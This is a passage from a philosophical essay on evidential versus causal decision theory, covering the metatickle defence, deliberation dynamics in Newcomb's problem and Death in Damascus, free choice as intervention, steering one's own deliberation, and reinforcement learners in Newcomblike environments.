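1. P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)
2. P(A | C) = P(A | not C)
3. P(C | A) = P(C | not A)
4. P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

Line 1 is Eells's assumption that, given the agent's beliefs and desires, the gene makes no further difference to whether the agent smokes. The agent is certain of T, so T can drop out, which gives line 2. Probabilistic independence is symmetric, which gives line 3. Line 4 follows if smoking is evidence about cancer only because it is evidence about the gene.

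In Newcomb's problem, C is whatever feature of the agent the predictor examined, and S is the presence of the million. Suppose an agent with a metatickle has a credence of 0.3 that the million is there, whichever act it imagines choosing. Then V and U are both 300,000 for taking one box and 301,000 for taking two.

Line 1 is the weak point. The common cause might affect the act in some other way, perhaps by changing how the agent turns its beliefs and desires into a choice. Eells assumed that a rational agent would regard any such influence as too small to matter, because the agent's training and whatever else made it rational would outweigh that influence.

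Richard Jeffrey reached a similar conclusion without mentioning common causes. He pointed out that an agent acts on the credences and desires it has at the end of deliberation, which may differ from the ones it started with. By then the agent knows what it will do and why, so acting gives it almost no new evidence. A prisoner in the Prisoner's Dilemma who has made up his mind already knows nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as he will after acting.

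Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if being fully rational includes knowing one's own mind. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who can't quite tell how strong their desires are, or whose choices are influenced by something else. These people can still face a Newcomb problem. Huttegger answers that every decision theory makes heavy demands, including CDT, which requires the agent to weigh all the relevant causal hypotheses. He wants to compare the best version of each theory, leaving aside whether people can meet its demands.

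The two theories may still disagree even when an agent has excellent self-knowledge. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern (2024) imagines a predictor that bases its forecast partly on the agent's inclination and partly on whether the agent will follow through on it. The agent can notice its inclination before it chooses, but it can't yet observe whether it follows through, so its act is still some evidence about the forecast.

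### Skyrms's objection

Neither Eells nor Jeffrey explained how deliberation brings the agent to the point where its act carries no evidence. Skyrms tried to model the process and found that the agent may never reach that point.

It helps to have a measure of how much evidence the act still carries. Let M be the proposition that the million is in the box, and let g be the gap between the agent's two conditional credences, P(M | one box) − P(M | two boxes). Then

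V(one box) − V(two boxes) = 1,000,000 × g − 1,000

and an evidentialist prefers one box whenever g is greater than 0.001. With the 99% predictor, g is 0.98. If g never changes, an evidentialist who keeps moving towards the better-looking act will end up taking one box.

Skyrms let the gap, g, change in the way he thought Eells's argument required. An agent that is nearly certain of what it will do has learned nearly everything about its own attitudes, while an undecided agent has more to learn. So g should shrink smoothly towards zero as the agent becomes more certain.

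Suppose, for example, that the gap is g = 3.92 × q × (1 − q), where q is the agent's credence that it will take one box. The gap is then 0.98 when the agent is evenly divided and zero when it is certain of either act. The evenly divided agent values taking one box at 979,000 more than taking two, so q rises and g begins to fall. When q reaches about 0.9997, g has fallen to 0.001 and the two acts are equally good. The agent stays there, because if q rose any further, two boxes would look better and q would fall back. Only an agent that starts out more than 99.97% sure of taking both boxes will end up certain to take both.

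Skyrms described the stalled agent as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Where the agent stalls, evidential decision theory permits either act, but CDT never permits one-boxing, so the theories still disagree.

Eells responded by giving the agent an urge to reach a decision, which makes it avoid states of indecision late in deliberation. Huttegger thinks this is in effect a new theory, because EDT doesn't evaluate whether someone procrastinates or rushes. Huttegger adds that it isn't clear why urgency should push the agent towards two boxes rather than one.

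### Huttegger's second process

Huttegger finds the fault in the link between g and q. Skyrms assumed that the correlation disappears when the agent becomes certain of its act, but deliberation can also end in indecision. When it does, the agent's act is still evidence about what is in the box, even though the metatickle was supposed to screen off that evidence.

So Huttegger separates the two processes. In the familiar first process, the agent becomes more confident that it will perform whichever act currently has the higher V. In the second, which he calls the independence dynamics, P(M | one box) and P(M | two boxes) move towards each other regardless of which act the agent is leaning towards, and stay equal once they meet.

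Suppose the gap starts at 0.98 and halves at each stage of deliberation. After nine halvings it is about 0.0019, and one-boxing is still ahead by 914. After ten it is just under 0.001, and two-boxing is ahead by 43. That lead then grows towards 1,000. The agent spends most of its deliberation becoming more confident that it will take one box, then reverses and ends up certain that it will take both.

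Huttegger shows that an agent that begins with any doubt about its act will end up at two-boxing if the two processes run smoothly and nothing else affects deliberation. His argument uses only the direction in which each quantity moves, so it applies to many rules for how fast they move. The agent's final credence that the million is there varies with the model. It is 50% in the simplest version, where the two conditional credences always add up to 1. When they can vary separately, the final credence depends on further assumptions, and Huttegger gives one set on which the agent becomes certain that the box is empty.

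He also explains why the agent shouldn't stop deliberating when the acts are tied in value. As long as the act and the prediction are correlated, more thought might still reveal something relevant. In his model the tie is also fragile, since a slight weakening of the correlation is enough to make taking two boxes look better and restart the deliberation.

This answers Skyrms, but it assumes that deliberation gradually removes the correlation. Huttegger doesn't think it always will. Deliberation can cycle without settling, and the agent may not have access to some of the evidence. In particular, an agent may believe that the predictor knows more than the agent does about how it decides. Huttegger says that an agent acts with integrity when its choice depends only on its credences, its utilities and a decision rule that it accepts. He claims only that the theories agree for agents who expect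 to act with integrity. Other agents may take one box. He sees nothing irrational in their beliefs, but he thinks they are in an uncomfortable position because they suspect that something besides their reasons is influencing their choice.

With these payoffs, g must fall below 0.001 for the two theories to agree. Suppose the agent has taken account of everything it knows about itself and still thinks the predictor has a 51% chance of being right about either act. Then g is 0.02 and taking one box is ahead by 19,000. This seems to seriously limit Huttegger's result. The agent's confidence in the predictor presumably comes from its record with other players, and if many of them also thought carefully about their own reasons, the record is some evidence that the predictor could see something they couldn't.

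### Khan's plane of indifference

Khan applied Huttegger's two processes to Death in Damascus, using the payoffs given earlier. Let x be the agent's credence that Death is in Aleppo if it stays, and y its credence that Death is in Aleppo if it flees. Then

V(stay) = 10x

V(flee) = 9 − 10y

and the two are equal when x + y = 0.9. In Newcomb's problem, where x and y are the agent's credences in the million given one box and given two, they are equal when x − y = 0.001. Replacing a difference with a sum changes the geometry.

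```
 Newcomb's problem        Death in Damascus

 y                        y
 |                /       |                /
 |  both boxes  /         |o             /
 |            /   o       |  o         /
 |          /   o         |    o     /
 |        /   o           |      o /   stay
 |      /   o             | flee / o
 |    /   o               |    /     o
 |  /   o   one box       |  /         o
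 |/   o                   |/             o
 +------------------ x    +------------------ x
```

Each point in a square is a pair of conditional credences, x and y, each between 0 and 1. On the line of slashes, x equals y, so the act carries no evidence about the state. Huttegger calls this line the Eells-Jeffrey manifold, and the independence dynamics always moves the agent towards it. On the line of circles, the two acts have the same V, and the labels show which act is better on each side. The distance between the lines on the left is greatly exaggerated. Khan's full picture adds a third dimension for the agent's leaning, which turns both lines into planes. The line of circles becomes the plane of indifference.

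In Newcomb's problem, the agent starts near the bottom right corner, at x = 0.99 and y = 0.01. The line of circles runs parallel to the line of slashes, so the agent must cross the circles to reach the slashes, and must arrive on the side where taking two boxes is better. This is true whichever path the agent takes, which confirms Huttegger's result.

In Death in Damascus, the agent starts near the top left corner, at x = 0.01 and y = 0.99. The lines in this case cross at right angles where both credences are 0.45, so the better act depends on where the agent reaches the slashes. If x and y move at the same rate, both reach 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4. If only y moves, it falls to 0.01, where staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing 8.9.

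Khan thinks the first of these paths is the most plausible, because the agent has no reason to trust either of its two credences more than the other. This is also the shortest path to the slashes. It runs parallel to the line of circles, so the side on which the agent starts determines what it does. With a 99% predictor, x + y is 1 throughout, and the agent becomes certain that it will stay in Damascus. EDT already recommended staying before the agent had thought about its own attitudes.

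The deliberating causalist, by contrast, ended up undecided, with a credence in fleeing of about 45%. The evidentialist would finish in the same state only if it took a less direct path and the two processes ran at exactly the right relative speeds, so that it reached the crossing point just when its credence in fleeing was also about 45%. Khan reasonably calls such a reconciliation forced.

However, the disagreement comes from a difference in credences. V and U are the same on the line of slashes, so a causalist would also stay in Damascus if it too had come to think that its act was no evidence about Death's whereabouts and gave Aleppo a credence of 0.5. The causalist who ends up undecided still has full confidence in Death's predictions. Huttegger notes that a causalist can also have metatickles, but Khan's comparison doesn't give it any.

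Khan says that in other problems it matters whether the plane of indifference meets the manifold, not at what angle. In the version of the Psychopath Button used earlier, the acts are tied whenever Paul's credence that he is a psychopath if he presses is 1/11. The line of ties also crosses the line of slashes. If his two conditional credences, 0.95 and 0.05, both move to 0.5, he doesn't press the button. If the higher one falls to 0.05, he presses it. The metatickle defence doesn't settle what Paul should do without an account of how self-knowledge should change these credences.

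### Is a free choice an intervention?

The metatickle defence fails when the predictor knows something about the agent that the agent can't find out. A more ambitious idea is that this doesn't matter, because no one could foresee a free choice. *Conditioning and Intervening* (Glymour and Meek 1994) provided the tools to make this idea precise, using graphs in which arrows run from causes to effects.

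An intervention, in their sense, is a cause from outside the rest of the graph that sets the value of a variable in it. Suppose that people who take a certain supplement get a disease less often, but only because they also exercise more. If researchers intervene by paying randomly chosen people to take the supplement, the correlation disappears, since these people take it for the money and not because they care about their health.

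A standard axiom for causal graphs, the causal Markov condition, implies that two things can be correlated only if one causes the other, they have a common cause, or we condition on a common effect. An intervention has no causes in the graph, so it should be independent of everything it doesn't affect, including a past prediction. If taking one box is an intervention, then P(M | one box) equals P(M), and the evidentialist's own formula favours taking two boxes. On this account, one-boxers and two-boxers can agree that an agent should maximise V but disagree about whether choosing is an intervention.

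But the agent has strong evidence that it isn't intervening, since the predictor has been right about nearly everyone. Stern describes how a two-boxer could respond. Perhaps a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention, and the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. The agent should then be confident that it isn't making a genuine choice, but should ignore that possibility and decide as if it were making one. This is consistent, but the agent has to set aside the situation it thinks it is almost certainly in.

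In *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* (2017), Wolfgang Schwarz raises three problems for the approach. First, there may be no intervention. Suppose the agent's character fully determines its choice, and the predictor sometimes errs only because it can't observe that character perfectly. Nothing then acts on the choice from outside, but the agent still has a decision to make, as a robot would. Second, an intervention needn't be anything the agent does. If random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make it reach for one box, they count as interventions in the technical sense, but they don't show what it should choose.

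Schwarz credits the third problem to Stern's earlier work. An agent can be sure that two things are causally unrelated and still treat one as evidence of the other. In Stern's example, two meteorologists forecast rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai. The first gives each event a chance of 0.8, the second gives each 0.4, and both treat the events as independent. Someone who thinks each forecaster equally likely to be right should have a credence of 0.6 in bad air. If it then rains in New Orleans, the first forecaster is probably right, and the credence in bad air should rise to about 0.67. Similarly, an agent who is unsure of the relevant chances may find that its own intervention is evidence about something it doesn't affect. An evidentialist would then act on that correlation, which is what treating acts as interventions was meant to prevent.

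Stern's solution limits the chances a genuine choice can have. The weaker of his two proposals requires the agent to be certain of the chance it will choose each option. In the forecasting example, the rain was informative only because the forecasters disagreed about how likely it was. By the same reasoning, if every hypothesis the agent takes seriously gives an act the same chance, performing that act can't favour one hypothesis over another, and the spurious correlation disappears.

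Stern's other, stricter proposal is that a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance. This also covers agents who have information about the future. Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better if the cause is smoking than if it is a genetic condition, so choosing to smoke would be good news about the baby's genes, although it can't change them. But the oracle's information raises her chance of smoking above one half, so by this standard she has no genuine choice.

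Stern doesn't argue that choices actually meet the stricter condition. He allows that it may well be false as an account of action, and says that this could start a new argument against CDT's recommendations. Someone with a strong, settled preference still seems to be choosing when they act on it.

In earlier work, Stern had suggested that the dispute between EDT and CDT is best understood as being about the nature of choice. Gallow replies that predictability matters to only one side. If an evidentialist thinks that the predictor can foresee its choice, taking one box has the highest V. If it thinks that it can choose in some way that the predictor can't foresee, taking both boxes in that way has the highest V. A causalist takes both boxes in either case because doing so is the dominant act. An assumption about free choice can therefore lead the evidentialist to take both boxes, but the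 causalist never relied on that assumption. Gallow's point seems decisive against the idea that the whole dispute is about whether choices are interventions, because the two sides would still disagree about what an agent should do if it were sure that its choice was predictable.

### Believing what one likes about one's own acts

Jeffrey came to think that Newcomb problems aren't decisions. He argued that an agent in one has so much evidence linking its acts to past states that it can't see itself as choosing freely. Joyce (2006), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replies that this underestimates what a deliberating agent can do. He argues that the agent's beliefs about an act it could perform now are closely tied to the act's immediate causes, so by making up its mind it creates new evidence, which can outweigh its earlier evidence. On his view, the agent is free to believe what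 it wants about its own acts while it deliberates.

Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, explains the idea by comparing a decision to a promise. Someone who says "I hereby promise" makes the promise by saying so, and needs no earlier evidence that they would make it. For Joyce, an agent likewise decides to take one box by coming to believe that it is deciding to, and the belief makes itself true. An agent whose friends all expect it to take both boxes can therefore disregard their prediction.

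Joyce developed this view partly in response to Isaac Levi, who held that deliberation "crowds out" prediction, so that an agent can't have credences about the acts it is choosing between. If Levi were right, the agents in Skyrms's and Huttegger's models couldn't exist, because they have such credences at every stage. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace Levi's view partly to the practice of measuring credences by bets. A bet on whether the agent will take one box adds a prize for taking it or for not taking it, so the agent's response would reveal which prize it prefers, not how likely it thinks the act is. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words, since Joyce counts an intention as a kind of belief and Levi doesn't. They also think Levi was defending something close to Joyce's claim that a deliberating agent may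 "legitimately ignore any evidence" about what it is likely to do.

Fernandes objects that an agent can be justified in holding a belief without having been justified in forming it. She describes a boy, Carlo, who has noticed that he always gets whatever he believes he will get for Christmas, because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. If Carlo came to believe that he would get a toy bear, the belief would be true and he would have good evidence for it. But he doesn't have that evidence yet, and Fernandes thinks he isn't justified in adopting the belief. Carlo isn't making a decision, so Joyce could deny that the cases are alike, but he would then need to explain why an agent who is deciding may adopt a belief without already having evidence for it when Carlo may not.

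Even if agents have this freedom, it doesn't make EDT recommend two boxes. An agent that makes itself certain of an act changes its credence in the million, but not its credence in the million given one box or given two, so V favours one box as strongly as before. Joyce wants the correlation to remain. As Gallow reports, he counts a case as a Newcomb problem only if the agent is certain that its act will match an earlier state of its brain and believes that the prediction correlates with that state. He uses the agent's freedom to show that someone in this position is still making a decision, and concludes that Newcomb problems are genuine counterexamples to EDT.

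## What if the agent can steer its deliberation, or the predictor can foresee where it ends?

Joyce holds that a deliberating agent is free to believe what it likes about its own acts. If so, the agent may be able to choose the leaning it starts from. This would gain it nothing in Newcomb's problem, because every undecided causalist ends up taking both boxes. It could matter in a problem with several equilibria, where the starting point determines what the agent ends up doing.

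### Setting one's own starting point

Suppose a predictor with 90% accuracy has put money in one of two boxes, and the agent may open only one of them.

| | Predictor foresaw left | Predictor foresaw right |
|---|---|---|
| Open left | 10 | 0 |
| Open right | 0 | 6 |

Let q be the agent's credence that it will open the left box. Its credence that the predictor foresaw left is then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q, so

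U(left) = 10 × (0.1 + 0.8q) = 1 + 8q

U(right) = 6 × (0.9 − 0.8q) = 5.4 − 4.8q

and the two are equal when q is about 0.344.

| Starting credence in left | U(left) | U(right) | Where deliberation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 4.92 | Right |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 4.44 | Right |
| 0.344 | 3.75 | 3.75 | Undecided |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | Left |
| 0.8 | 7.4 | 1.56 | Left |

An agent at exactly 0.344 would stay there, but the slightest push in either direction would send it all the way to one box or the other. Harper counts it as a merit of Skyrms's model that it can narrow down a large set of equilibria in this way. The model doesn't rule out either left or right, though, since each attracts any agent that starts near enough to it.

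Opening the left box is better news than opening the right (V is 9 for left and 5.4 for right), so an evidentialist opens the left box whatever it initially expects to do. The causalist's answer varies with its expectations. *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (Hare and Hedden, 2015) uses the term Decision Dependence for the idea that what an agent ought to do can depend on what it believes it will do.

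Now suppose the agent has some control over q. Its credence in left is 0.2, and the boxes are already full. Spending a minute thinking about the left box's attractions might raise that credence above 0.344, and ordinary deliberation would then lead the agent to choose left. Should it spend the minute?

A causalist evaluates steering like any other act. Steering left leads the agent to open the left box but doesn't affect what is inside, so its causal expected utility is 10 times the agent's present credence that the money is there, or 2.6. Steering right is worth 4.44. The agent should therefore let its deliberation run without interfering, and it will end up with the right box. An agent that started at 0.5 should steer left, but it would have ended up with the left box anyway. The threshold for steering is the same 0.344 as before, because in each state steering towards a box pays the same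 as opening it.

If the agent steers its deliberation only after the prediction, causal decision theory therefore gives the same verdict about how to deliberate as it gave about what to choose. If the agent could have steered before the predictor examined it, steering would have helped cause the prediction, and left would have won by 9 to 5.4. A comment on the essay *can you control the past* describes the same limit in an agent that rewrites its whole decision theory on causal grounds. The rewritten agent would one-box for predictors who examine it after the change but still two-box for those who examined it before, even if they had foreseen the rewrite.

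An agent that understands its own deliberation can foresee that a credence of 0.2 leads to the right box, so that credence is out of date and the agent should already be almost certain that it will end up there. This makes left look worse. With q at zero, left is worth 1 and right 5.4. If the agent is certain that it will steer left, left is worth 9 and right 0.6. So the steering problem has the same two self-supporting answers as the box problem, and control over one's expectations about steering would produce the same pair again.

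Arntzenius would not let the outcome depend on where deliberation starts. In *No Regrets*, he concedes that deliberation could lead an agent to the worse of two equilibria, which he thinks "a bit unfortunate for an ideally rational person". He therefore adds to his theory that an ideally rational agent is always in an equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats. In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz considers a similar rule, on which the agent chooses directly, from its ratifiable options, the one that would be worth most if chosen. Both rules select the left box.

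The trouble with both rules is that they rank equilibria by how good it would be to learn that one was in them. Suppose the predictor also adds 5 to each box whenever it predicted that the agent would open the right one. The agent's choice doesn't affect whether it gets this bonus, so the gap between U(left) and U(right) is unchanged for every q. But ending at left is now worth 9.5 and ending at right 9.9, so both rules switch to the right box. A million already sitting in an opaque box is the same kind of bonus, and a causalist is someone who refuses to be moved by it. Neither rule leads to one-boxing, since one-boxing isn't ratifiable, but both use evidential reasoning to choose between equilibria when there is more than one. Schwarz separately worries that an agent that leaps changes its beliefs without new evidence, unlike Skyrms's agent.

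Gallow has a rule that avoids the difficulty. Commenting on *Decision problems without equilibria*, a later post by Schwarz, he says that an agent should choose the option that gives the best news about how much good the choice is doing. An agent that opens the left box learns that left is worth 9 and right would have been worth 0.6, a difference of 8.4. For the right box the difference is 5.4 − 1 = 4.4. The bonus changes neither difference, so the rule favours left with or without it, and from any starting point. This looks like the best argument for left that a causalist could accept. But Gallow's rule replaces the rule of maximising U, and an agent that keeps maximising U doesn't reach his answer by gaining more control over its deliberation.

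The source of the 0.2 probably determines how much the dependence on starting points should worry a causalist. If the agent has a long record of opening right-hand boxes, its low credence in left is decent evidence about what the predictor saw, and acting on that credence makes sense. If the 0.2 reflects a passing mood, it seems a poor basis for the choice.

### When the predictor foresees how indecision ends

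In every case so far, deliberation has had a state it could settle in. In an unstable problem, that state is indecision. Skyrms guarantees that it exists by setting the value of indecision to the average of the acts' utilities, weighted by the agent's leanings. Schwarz thinks this average is sometimes wrong. He regards indecision as a mental state that causes an act by a chancy process, and he asks what happens if a predictor can foresee the outcome.

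In Death in Damascus without the fare, suppose death is worth −10 and survival 0. An evenly undecided agent thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going to either is worth −5, and so is the average of the two. But if Death has foreseen where the agent's indecision will take it, an undecided agent is certain to die, and its indecision is worth −10. Choosing either city outright still looks worth −5 to the agent, so it has reason to stop being undecided. But it has no reason to settle on either city, because neither is ratifiable.

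Schwarz makes the case more vivid by supposing that Death foresees the outcome of indecision perfectly but predicts outright choices correctly only 60% of the time. An agent that simply chooses a city does better than an undecided one, with a 40% chance of survival rather than none. But whichever city it chooses, it will think that the other would have given it a 60% chance.

A causalist should be wary of that temptation. The figures of 40% and zero are chances of survival conditional on each way of deciding, and EDT compares options by such conditional chances. Death has already gone to one city or the other, and how the agent decides won't change which one.

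Schwarz's next case supports steering more strongly. Death's sister is watching the agent and will kill it at once if it ends its deliberation undecided. Because she reacts to the agent's present state of mind, the agent can cause her to hold back by avoiding indecision, so steering its deliberation is worthwhile by the causalist's own standard. Death still predicts outright choices with 60% accuracy, and neither city is ratifiable.

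This case is aimed partly at Arntzenius, who treats indecision as just having certain credences about one's acts. On his view there is no chancy process for Death to foresee, but the sister can punish the credences themselves. Schwarz also thinks decision theory should provide instructions for building an ideal agent, not just an account of what to believe about one's acts, and that these instructions should cover cases where no act is ratifiable.

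Gallow doubts that there are any problems without equilibria. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule for revising credences must leave at least one set of credences unchanged, and he argues that this holds whatever we count as an option. If we count remaining undecided as a third option, the problem looks like this.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −10 | 0 |
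| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −10 |
| Remain undecided | −10 | −10 |

The only equilibrium in this table has a credence of one half in each city and zero in remaining undecided. But an agent with those credences is undecided. The theory would therefore both require and forbid indecision, and Gallow takes this contradiction as a reason not to treat indecision as an option.

Schwarz agrees that indecision isn't a further option, although in the earlier post he had been drawn to the idea that it is. He still thinks indecision can be the solution to a decision problem, and that any theory which allows this must take into account the possibility that someone will punish indecision. Gallow's half-and-half state counts as an equilibrium only if its value is the average of the two cities' values, which leaves out the punishment. If the agent includes the punishment, the state is no longer an equilibrium,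 and the contradiction disappears.

I think Schwarz has the stronger argument about the value of indecision, but the theorem raises a further issue about the sister.

Arntzenius relied on the same theorem and noted that it fails if a predictor's behaviour jumps when the agent's credences change only slightly. The sister behaves like this if she spares an agent that is certain and strikes one that is almost certain. Arntzenius thinks we can ignore such predictors because the laws of physics are probably continuous, so no physical system could make the jump.

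Suppose, then, that the sister's chance of striking rises continuously with the agent's uncertainty, from zero when it is certain to one when it is evenly divided. An equilibrium now exists at even division, because she is equally likely to strike whichever city the agent chooses, which gives it no reason to prefer one. Continuity guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that anybody should want to reach it. Here Skyrms's process leads the agent straight to even division, where the sister kills it.

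Some years earlier, in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, Schwarz described an odder case with no predictor. A driver must take the second exit to get home. The first exit leads somewhere disastrous, taking neither leads to a motel, and she can't tell which exit she has reached. If she decides to exit, she is probably at the first exit and should go on, but if she decides to go on, she may well be at the second and should exit.

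Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives her a 1/4 chance of getting home. But once she has settled on the coin, she thinks it 3/4 likely that she is at the first exit. Driving on from there would get her home if the next toss told her to leave, so driving on is worth 3/8 to her, more than tossing the coin. (Schwarz gives the value of driving on as 1/2, a slip that doesn't affect his conclusion.) He finds that no bias in the coin would help. The calculation uses a disputed way of assigning credences to one's own location, so the cases with Death and his sister are safer to rely on.

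### Dionysos in Damascus

A problem can also have an equilibrium that looks worse than having none. Schwarz, who credits Skyrms with the basic objection, illustrates it with a black box and a white box filled by an almost perfect predictor. If the predictor foresaw that the agent would open the black box, it put $2 in that box and $1,000,000 in the white one. If it foresaw that the agent would open the white box, it put $1 in that box and $1,000 in the black one. The agent may also open neither box and collect one cent, and if the predictor foresaw that, it left both boxes empty. Opening neither is the only ratifiable act, although an agent that opens either box can count on at least a dollar.

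A causalist has a good reply here, because the agent can remain undecided. When it is about 99.9% inclined towards the white box, it values each box at about $999, and Skyrms's process leads to that state from almost any starting point. An agent would end up with the cent only if it began almost certain that it would open neither box.

Schwarz's Dionysos in Damascus rules out this reply. The agent can go to Aleppo, stay in Damascus or go to Homs. The god Dionysos has very probably foreseen where it will end up, even if it gets there through indecision. If he foresaw Aleppo or Damascus, he will be waiting in that city to draw the agent into an unpleasant orgy. If he foresaw Homs, he will release a gas that kills everyone in the other two cities. Whatever Dionysos foresaw, another god is waiting in Homs to torture the agent.

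| | Foresaw Aleppo | Foresaw Damascus | Foresaw Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Deciding on Aleppo or Damascus is self-undermining, as in the original story, and indecision between them doesn't help because Dionysos foresees how it ends. Deciding on Homs is ratifiable because an agent that has decided to go there expects the gas and prefers torture at −20 to death at −25. Schwarz thinks this is the only equilibrium, though he isn't certain.

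Going to Homs seems crazy when the alternative is a mild embarrassment. Schwarz points out that the agent could defend itself as two-boxers do. It could say that Dionysos knew it was rational and set out the gas accordingly, so its only choice was between torture and death. It may wish that Dionysos had thought it irrational, but it can't change that now.

This defence of going to Homs is weaker than the defence of two-boxing that it copies. Taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor foresaw, so a two-boxer can justify the choice without any view about what it will choose. Homs is better in only one column of the table, and the agent has reason to believe it is in that column only if it already expects to go to Homs. With equal credence in all three cities, and a Dionysos who never errs, going to Aleppo or Damascus is worth about −8.7 and going to Homs about −13.3. Homs becomes the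 better option only when the agent is about two-thirds inclined to go there. A causalist can therefore refuse to go to Homs without giving up any of the reasons for two-boxing.

Gallow would also avoid Homs, because someone who goes there learns that this is 5 better than going to either of the other cities, while someone who goes to Aleppo learns that this is 9 better than going to Homs. If the gas were worth −30 instead of −25, the first figure would rise to 10, and Gallow would send the agent to Homs. He accepts this even though going there would be terrible news about the world, because on his view the agent should consider only the news about what its choice contributes.

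### Choosing without an equilibrium

Schwarz lists several possible responses to a problem with no equilibrium and doesn't commit to any of them. Perhaps every option is irrational and the agent faces a genuine dilemma. Perhaps decision theory gives no verdict, and nothing is either forbidden or permitted. Or it may be indeterminate whether the agent is permitted to go to Aleppo. Each response is consistent, but all are hard to accept in the case with Death's sister, because they give the agent no more reason to pick a city, with a 40% chance of survival, than to dither until she kills it.

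The remaining possibility is a backup rule that ranks the unstable options. The obvious candidate is to take the option that would be worth most if chosen, which favours picking a city (−6) over indecision (−10). But this rule maximizes V, so a causalist has to explain why it doesn't also apply to Newcomb's problem, where it would favour taking one box.

Schwarz's remarks suggest an answer. The agent can set aside its reason against going to Aleppo because it knows that the same reason would count against Damascus if it chose Damascus. In Newcomb's problem, the reason against taking only one box is the thousand dollars left behind, which doesn't count against taking both. The answer seems principled, and it also covers Dionysos, where the objections to Aleppo and Damascus mirror each other. But Homs is an equilibrium, so a causalist who accepts the answer there no longer uses the rule only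 as a backup.

Schwarz also sketches a way to assess groups of options together. The value of "Aleppo or Damascus" is the average of the values of its members. Given that the agent will go to one of the two with equal probability, that average is about −0.5, while Homs is worth −10. The pair is therefore ratifiable even though neither city is. The agent would find the best ratifiable group and discard every option outside it. They would then stay in a stable state of indecision within the group if such a state exists, and otherwise pick any member.

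As sketched, a group has only to beat the options outside it, so the whole menu always qualifies, because no options are outside it. In Newcomb's problem with the 99% predictor, an evenly divided agent would value the whole menu at 500,500 and taking both boxes, given that it takes both, at only 11,000. It would keep the whole menu, find no stable indecision there, and conclude that it may take one box. A causalist can block this by requiring that no single member of a group beat the group's average. Two-boxing beats the menu's average by 500, so the menu fails this test. The two cities in the Dionysos case pass because they are tied.

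Armendt needs no backup rule, because he lets the agent act on the beliefs it has when deliberation stops, and Death's sister is a good reason to stop early. On his view, most agents would also avoid Homs, since few would start out two-thirds inclined to go there. But the view gives no grounds for criticizing an agent that did start with that inclination, which would go to Homs and be right to do so by its own standards. Someone who wants one answer for every agent would have the same complaint here as about the left and right boxes.

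### Agents that learn from rewards

Computer scientists have met these difficulties in a different form. A reinforcement learning agent chooses repeatedly, estimates the average reward from each action, and comes to favour the action with the highest estimate. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied such agents when the rewards depend both on the action the agent takes and on its policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its actions.

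Their main theorem is that if the learner's policy settles, it settles on a ratifiable one, meaning that every action the learner still takes has the highest expected reward under that policy. The theorem assumes that the learner keeps trying every action, that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles, and that it increasingly picks whatever looks best.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5, and the chance that the opaque box holds 10 equals the policy's probability of taking one box. Always taking one box would earn 10 a round. But under any given policy, the rounds in which the learner takes both boxes pay 5 more on average, so it can settle only on always taking both, which earns 5. This result depends on the predictor reading the policy rather than the individual act. If the predictor foresaw each act and the learner couldn't randomise unpredictably,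 one-boxing would pay more, and an ordinary learner could discover that.

The shortfall can be much larger. Another of their examples reverses Death's sister by penalizing the agent for being too decided. The first of two actions always yields 1 more than the second, but both rewards fall steeply as the policy moves away from an even mixture. The best policy mixes almost evenly and earns about 0.5, while the only ratifiable policy always takes the first action and earns −24.

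There can also be several ratifiable policies. Consider a learner whose opponent copies its policy, where each player gets 2 if both choose one action and 1 if both choose the other. Always choosing the first action is ratifiable, as is always choosing the second, or choosing the first a third of the time. The theorem doesn't rule out that the learner will settle on the second action, which gives each player only 1.

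Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards vary continuously with the policy, but, as with Arntzenius's equilibria, the agent may not reach it. In Death in Damascus the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate never mixes evenly, so its policy can't converge. A learner whose action probabilities vary smoothly with its estimates, and which comes to favour the highest estimate slowly enough, reliably converged in simulations of an asymmetric version of the problem. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which even this kind of learner almost surely never settles, because learning moves it away from the only ratifiable policy when it gets close. In a form of rock-paper-scissors where a loss is ten times as large as a win, their simulated learners kept switching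 between actions at longer and longer intervals. They conjecture that even the long-run frequencies of the actions don't converge.

Similar results hold when the other party is learning too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that no single algorithm is both rational and sure to converge in general games, and that a standard learner cycles in matching pennies, which has the same structure as Death in Damascus. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the problem to a target that moves as the others learn, and cites a 2003 impossibility theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), two identical learners that treat themselves as part of the world they are predicting either always defect against each other or come to cooperate, again depending on their starting points. A prior that favours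 simple worlds leads them to cooperate, since a world with two identical agents is simpler to describe than one with two different agents.

None of this counts directly against causalists who two-box. A deliberating agent faces one prediction that is already fixed, whereas a learner faces a new prediction every round, and its policy helps to cause each one. A causalist who could choose the learner's policy in advance would therefore want it to take one box. The learner doesn't account for its policy's effect on the predictions because it assigns values only to actions, not to policies.

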